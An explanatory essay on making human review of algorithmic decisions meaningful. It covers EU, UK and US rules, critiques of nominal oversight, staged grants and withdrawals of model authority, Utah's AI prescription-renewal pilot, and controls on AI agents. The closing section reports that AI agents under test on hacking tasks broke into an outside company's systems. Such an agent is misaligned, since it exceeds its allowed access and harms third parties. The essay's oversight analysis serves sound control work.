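Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard, reverse or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as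 credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Britain has become more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law and allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

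American rules on insurance denials focus on who signs them. A Medicare Advantage insurer, a private company that provides Medicare benefits, must have a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise review any denial made on medical grounds. The decision must rest on the patient's own circumstances. CMS, the federal Medicare agency, told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending it. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing something close to this, although their surviving claims rest on the contract. Some states go further for the insurers they regulate. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to exercise independent medical judgement on each denial, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

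In January 2026, CMS also began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare, including skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment. Each company earns a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for its performance on other measures. The clinician can formally disagree with the software, but her employer earns more when she agrees with its recommendation to refuse payment.

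| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with official guidance | Authority and competence to change the result, and attention to all relevant data | Time, penalties, feedback |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding of the system, power to reverse or stop it, training and support | Time per case, penalties, feedback |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Most of what "meaningful" means |
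| Medicare Advantage rules | Relevant medical expertise and a decision on the patient's own circumstances | Time, penalties, feedback |
| WISeR | A clinical licence and a personal decision on each refusal | The employer's financial interest |

These rules mainly cover a reviewer's power, information and competence. None sets a minimum time per case or expressly requires an institution to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so a qualified doctor with 72 seconds per file could formally comply with most of them.

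### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, sees a more basic problem than loose drafting. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and decide when to override it. Research suggests that people cannot do this well, so requiring it will not reliably correct mistakes.

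He also argues that such rules cause harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, which makes the tool easier to defend but no better. When something goes wrong, the front-line reviewer takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system. On this view, Cigna's signatures would be worse than useless, because without them the company would have had to defend the list itself.

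Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution before it adopts a tool. The institution would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

One reply is that existing decision methods usually haven't passed such a test either. Suppose an institution decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 12% of them wrong. If a tool would lower that rate to 10%, waiting two years to gather proof would lead to 400 more wrong decisions. If the tool would instead raise the rate to 14%, the delay would prevent 400. The rule's value therefore depends on how often proposed tools are worse than what they replace, which nobody knows in general. An institution can reduce the harm from waiting by testing the tool on a small random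 share of cases, which Green's proposal allows.

Gaube and colleagues offer a partial answer by spreading oversight across several layers. A radiologist may correct a single report, while developers watch for drift across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can order the model retrained. Aggregate data can show that a tool is harsher on one group of patients, which no reviewer can tell from one file. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an institution would need evidence to call its oversight effective. Their approach accepts much of Green's argument about the lone reviewer.

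Baum and Laux reach a conclusion close to Green's by a different argument. As Faas and colleagues describe their work, a person who must approve every output is one more step in producing the decision, and routine approval provides no oversight. For Baum and Laux, oversight requires someone outside the normal process who can stop or change its results.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. Someone refused a loan may want to explain that a debt belonged to a former husband, and a person can listen and look into it. Green's evidence about accuracy doesn't count against this kind of review, which brings in private information the model never had. But the reviewer needs enough time to listen, so this argument doesn't justify having someone sign off on decisions in batches.

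Green seems right that a legal requirement for a reviewer is not evidence of a safeguard, but that doesn't mean review can never be one. In the earlier example of a reviewer who caught 40% of errors, review did harm while the model was good and helped once the model had degraded. Green's argument does rule out counting on that help without having measured it.

### Arrangements that might make review work

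An institution can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's output. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as making them wait for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations, but they liked the designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

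Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the same idea in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, the extra step did not make them slower.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the model's output catch a larger share of its errors but also overturn a larger share of its correct outputs. If the model is wrong in 15% of cases, there are 85 correct outputs for every 15 wrong ones, so a one-point rise in the share of correct outputs overturned cancels out a 5.7-point rise in the share of errors caught. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, it cancels out a 49-point rise. Judging first therefore makes most sense where the model is often wrong. It is also useful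 for measurement, because it records what people would have decided alone.

Planted errors test reviewers and give them practice. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 cases a day and the model gets eight of them (2%) wrong. Adding 12 planted errors raises the share of wrong outputs to about 5% and adds 14 minutes to her day. After 20 working days she has seen 240 planted errors, enough to estimate a catch rate near 40% to within about 3 percentage points.

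Planted errors may also help the reviewer stay alert by making errors more frequent. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The practice worked largely by making people more willing to report a target, so false alarms are likely to rise too. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones. If they are all crude, reviewers will learn to spot crude errors, and the measured catch rate will overstate how often they catch real ones. The institution also needs a reliable way to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

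Reviewers' missed errors can be estimated without invented cases by having a second person review a random sample of files without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 genuine errors in the sample and the second finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore caught 40% of the first one's errors. If she catches errors at that rate generally, her 20 imply about 50 in all, so 12 escaped both reviewers. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two miss errors independently, and in practice both tend to miss the hard ones. Two reviewers who have both seen the model's output are even less independent, so at least one of them should judge without it.

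Many institutions require reviewers to give written reasons for overriding a model. This may improve the overrides, but if reviewers can accept the output without explanation, it also makes disagreeing more work. It is fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances. There is some evidence that having to justify decisions helps. In a simulated flying task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described in 2000, people who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the automation. The participants were students, though, and the result may not apply to an insurance doctor who can paste in a standard paragraph. Reasons are worth collecting only if somebody reads them and can tell which ones are based on the case file.

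A separate appeal gives the case to someone who didn't make the first decision and lets the affected person add facts. In Medicare Advantage, appeals usually succeed, but few denials are appealed. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and the insurers overturned more than 80% of those appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. That makes over 300,000 reversals, or roughly one in ten denials. The 2.8 million denials that weren't appealed stood without a second review.

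An insurer or regulator could estimate how many of the denials that patients never appealed were wrong by automatically sending a random sample through the same appeal process. With 1,000 cases, the standard error on the reversal rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points. The sample would include people who were too ill to appeal or didn't know they could. Their files would lack the extra evidence that a determined family gathers, so the sample would probably understate how many denials were wrong. It would still give a far better estimate than the 90% in the complaint against UnitedHealth, and each reversal would get a patient the care that the insurer should have covered.

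## Granting and withdrawing authority in stages

An institution that has measured how well its model and its reviewers perform can widen the model's authority one step at a time. Each step requires evidence, approval from someone who doesn't profit from granting it, and a condition for reversing the step.

### Four steps

| Step | What the model does | Evidence needed to begin | Who approves | What reverses it |
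|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Predicts on live cases while the people deciding see nothing | Good results on past local cases | Head of the service | Missing or late inputs |
| Advice | Shows its output to staff, who decide | Results on live cases at least as good as the staff's | Head of the service, after an independent check | Staff decide worse with the advice than without it |
| Decisions within limits | Decides one class of cases | A low enough upper bound on serious failures, and a tested fallback | Senior committee, and a regulator where the law requires it | A trigger set in advance |
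| Wider limits | Decides further classes | New evidence from those classes | The same bodies, as a new application | Return to the earlier limits |

A wrong prediction harms nobody while the model runs silently. Most of what silent running reveals comes from cases where the model and the staff disagree, because cases where they agree can't show which is better. Suppose a hospital follows up 3,000 cases, and the model and the staff disagree on 150. If the model is right in 90 of those and the staff in 60, the difference of 30 is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fair evidence that the model is slightly better. A court would learn less, because it can't check the model's advice to release someone whom the judge jailed.

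Silent running also can't show what staff will do with the output. At the advice step, the institution should withhold the output in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did. Otherwise, after a year, nobody will know how staff would have decided without it.

Once the model decides cases, limits on its authority can cover the type of case, the size of the decision, the number of decisions per day or the direction of error. Kentucky, for example, lets its score be used to release a defendant but not to jail one. It makes sense to begin with reversible decisions and widen one limit at a time, so that the cause of any new failure is easier to find. Gans also shows, in his model of uneven AI performance, that users are slow to learn where an AI is reliable when its tasks vary in many ways.

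### How many clean cases a step needs

Suppose a serious failure has probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean cases, the institution can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To claim a rate under 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean cases. With one failure it needs about 4,700 cases in all, and with two about 6,300.

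A good model can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. Allowing two failures in 6,300 cases raises its chance of passing to 39%. The institution should choose the rule before it sees any results, because if it restarts the count after each failure and waits for a clean run, it will eventually pass any model.

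The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 40% of failures, the bound becomes 7.5/*n*, and the same claim needs 7,500 cases with no failure found. Repeated cases also count for less. If 1,000 patients each renew a prescription three times, and a mistake about a patient recurs each time, the 3,000 renewals count as about 1,000 cases.

The claim no longer holds if later cases differ from the tested ones. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 patients had kidney disease. For patients like them the bound is 3/30, or 10%, so a clinic that treats mostly kidney patients can't rely on the figure of 1 in 1,000. A new version of the model also needs new evidence. Some institutions can never collect enough cases. A central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would need 375 years to reach 3,000 decisions.

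### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing staged authority for prescription renewals. An AI system made by Doctronic checks a patient's identity, reads a photograph of the old label and looks up the prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. State and federal laws don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

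The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for the system's prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor.

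If there were no serious failures among the 250 patients in the first phase, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug if each renewed one prescription. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a stricter threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so this threshold would require more than 2,000 checked renewals.

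Monthly sampling in the last phase would be an unreliable way to detect dangerous renewals. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 100 were dangerous, a 5% sample would include at least one dangerous renewal in only about 39% of months.

TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who thought 69% of those referrals appropriate. Doctors therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all requests and with a referral in about 9%. Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task, so that figure was weak evidence about renewals.

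About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample is small and that the reviewing doctors are Doctronic's own. The state has begun an independent review.

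The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark for any of them, so nobody can tell from it whether 91% is good enough to move to the next phase. This matters because of who decides: the state's AI office made the agreement with the state's licensing division, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of it only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer about the first phase, but it doesn't help determine whether the second should begin.

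The agreement also protects Doctronic's doctors from discipline just for being the named prescriber on a renewal. In the later phases, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had not looked at it before the patient took the drug. This is another case of nominal review, but one the state has openly agreed to.

Utah can withdraw the authority easily, because either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement expires after 12 months unless the state grants a single extension, and it sets no failure rate that would end the pilot automatically. The state can also narrow the pilot's scope. Several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, have already come off the list of covered drugs after safety complaints, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of Associated Press reporting. The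 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the system should also need access to patients' health records, which might contain facts that patients forget to mention.

The experiment has grown to include pilots by four companies and involve two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's results are not evidence about the other companies' systems.

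### Changes approved in advance, and the new bank guidance

The FDA lets manufacturers get some changes to medical AI approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's final guidance, from December 2024, the plan should describe each change, set out a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to refit a mammography model for new scanners and release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

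Unlike Utah's agreement, these plans set the test before anyone has seen the result. But a change must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover giving radiologists a more accurate score, but generally not letting the model read scans without them. So the FDA's scheme makes it easier to update a model, but not to widen its authority.

SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve, had been the standard reference for banks since 2011. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the guidance to national banks. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators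 rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs the model before then, it should consider controls such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. Before extending a model to a new purpose, it should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change.

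All of this fits the four steps, but the guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new, and leaves each bank to work out its own controls for them. The regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG.

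### Authority as a weight that moves

Instead of moving in steps, an institution could adjust a model's authority continually. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a single-author preprint, proposes a way to do this. The institution carries out

α × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (the reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from an existing process that somebody has validated independently. As with the earlier forecast weights, α measures the AI's authority, but here the institution chooses it anew each period from a short list of levels.

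The choice depends on what Dixon calls the governance state, which includes the probabilities of conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a market is calm or in crisis. It also includes the AI's past reliability and stated confidence, both recommendations, and a measure called Belief-at-Risk.

Suppose last month's probabilities were 90% calm and 10% crisis. A calm market stays calm 95% of the time, and a crisis continues 80% of the time, so the probability of a crisis this month is 12.5% before any new evidence. The AI's reading of this month's news gives 40% calm and 60% crisis. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results to total 100% gives an 18% chance of crisis.

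Belief-at-Risk is *H*(1 + *D*)*C*, where *H* measures how uncertain the probabilities are, from 0 to 1, *D* measures how far they have moved since the last period, and *C* is the expected harm. If the harm is 1 in a crisis and 0 in calm, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 0.05 to 0.12 in this example.

The institution then picks the level of authority, α, with the best expected result, counting effects on later periods and subtracting penalties for operational risk, for α times Belief-at-Risk, for departing from the reference and for intervening. As a simplified example, suppose the AI's recommendation is worth 0.2 more than the reference and the penalty for departing from the reference is 0.1α². If only these and Belief-at-Risk matter, the best α is (0.2 − Belief-at-Risk)/0.2, which falls from 0.77 to 0.39 as the danger grows.

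The Belief-at-Risk penalty weakens when conditions are worst, because *H* falls towards zero as the institution becomes almost certain of a crisis. Once beliefs have settled at a 99% probability of crisis, the penalty is only 0.08, lower than at 18%, though the other terms may still limit the AI's authority. The AI can also affect its own authority, because its probabilities feed into the institution's beliefs. Dixon proves that changing only the AI's stated confidence leaves α the same, but an AI whose probabilities are confidently wrong can make conditions seem more certain than they are.

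Dixon compared his policy with five alternatives in simulated markets: a fixed weight, a threshold on stated confidence, a weight based only on past reliability, a set of rules modelled on SR 11-7, and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the decision towards the reference when evidence for the AI is weak. Shrinkage scored highest when the AI was persistently poor, at −0.0016 against −0.0022 for Dixon's policy. His policy scored highest when the AI was unstable, improving or good. With an improving AI it scored 0.0557, against 0.0077 for the SR 11-7 rules, which came second.

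The score penalises giving the AI authority when risk is high. His policy is built to maximise something close to this score, so the comparison favours it. On risk-adjusted investment returns, his policy only tied with the confidence threshold, at an average rank of third out of six. The table gives average annual growth in a separate set of 500 simulations per scenario.

| AI in the simulation | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
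|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoids most of the loss from a bad AI but captures only about a third of the gain from a perfect one. Much of the protection comes from having a sound reference to return to.

Dixon also replayed past market data with stored AI outputs, which he altered to make them better or worse. Risk-adjusted returns were higher under his policy than under the AI alone in two of four versions and lower in the other two. In another test on the same data, he improved the AI's evidence, and its authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as intended, but the risk-adjusted return fell from 1.54 to −0.08. He was testing whether authority responds sensibly to evidence, and it mostly did. These tests don't show that an institution using the policy would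 make better decisions.

### What a fallback needs

Staff can take over from a model only if they still practise making the decisions themselves. Since people may lose skill or attention when a model does the work, an institution should keep giving them a random share of ordinary cases. It can also use these cases to measure how accurate the staff currently are.

Withdrawing a model's authority also requires enough staff to take over its cases. If a model decides 400 cases a day and the institution has only two reviewers who can decide 48 each, switching the model off adds 304 cases to the backlog every day. The institution should decide beforehand which cases go first and what happens to people while they wait. An earlier version of the model could decide some of the cases, but not if the same change has made both versions wrong.

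Somebody also has to test the off switch. A hospital could turn the model off for one day each quarter, without warning staff, and record how long the handover takes and how many errors follow. Staff may find, for example, that they can't open the files without the supplier's software.

The trigger for withdrawing authority should specify a number, the data it comes from, who must act on it and how soon they must act. Setting it in advance matters because people who have invested in a model can usually find a reason to dismiss one bad month. The person responsible for acting shouldn't lose a bonus for doing so.

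Withdrawing a model too readily also does harm. Suppose a model decides 200 cases a month and errs in 10% of them, or 20% once it has degraded, while staff err in 15%. Switching to staff and back causes delays and confusion as harmful as 20 errors. If an alarm is false and takes three months to clear, withdrawal adds 30 errors, so the total harm is equivalent to 50 errors. If the alarm is real and repairs take six months, withdrawal prevents 60 errors, a net gain of 40 after subtracting the harm from switching. The institution should withdraw the model only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 50/90, or about 56%. The earlier expert's reports of sudden changes were right 14% of the time, which was good reason to check recent cases but not to withdraw the model.

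Using a single error threshold to withdraw and restore authority can cause needless switching when the model is about as good as the staff. If both err in 15% of cases and the institution switches whenever the model's monthly error rate crosses 15%, it will switch about six times a year by chance. Withdrawing authority above 19% and restoring it below 11% would reduce that to less than once a year, though the institution would be slower to react to a real decline. After losing authority, the model should keep making predictions that aren't used in decisions, because otherwise the institution will have no evidence for restoring it. Often a smaller reduction in authority is enough, such as sending more cases to reviewers.

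### When the model can act

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, moving money or running programs. The institution must limit these actions as well as the cases the agent handles, because the agent may take an unexpected route to a permitted goal. The institution must specify which actions the agent may take, on which systems, up to what amount, and which of them need a person's approval first. Passwords and permissions that the agent cannot change are a firmer limit than written instructions.

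Small risks also add up over a task. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going outside the limits, a task with 50 actions has nearly a 5% chance of doing so at least once. To keep the risk per task below 1 in 1,000, the rate per action must be below about 1 in 50,000.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents had no authority over any real decision, but they could still act, so they could do damage in a test that would be harmless for a model that only predicts. Silent running for an agent therefore requires a copy of the working environment with no connection to the real one. Switching an agent off doesn't undo what it has already done, so its fallback also needs a log of all its actions, as well as staff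 who know how to reverse them.
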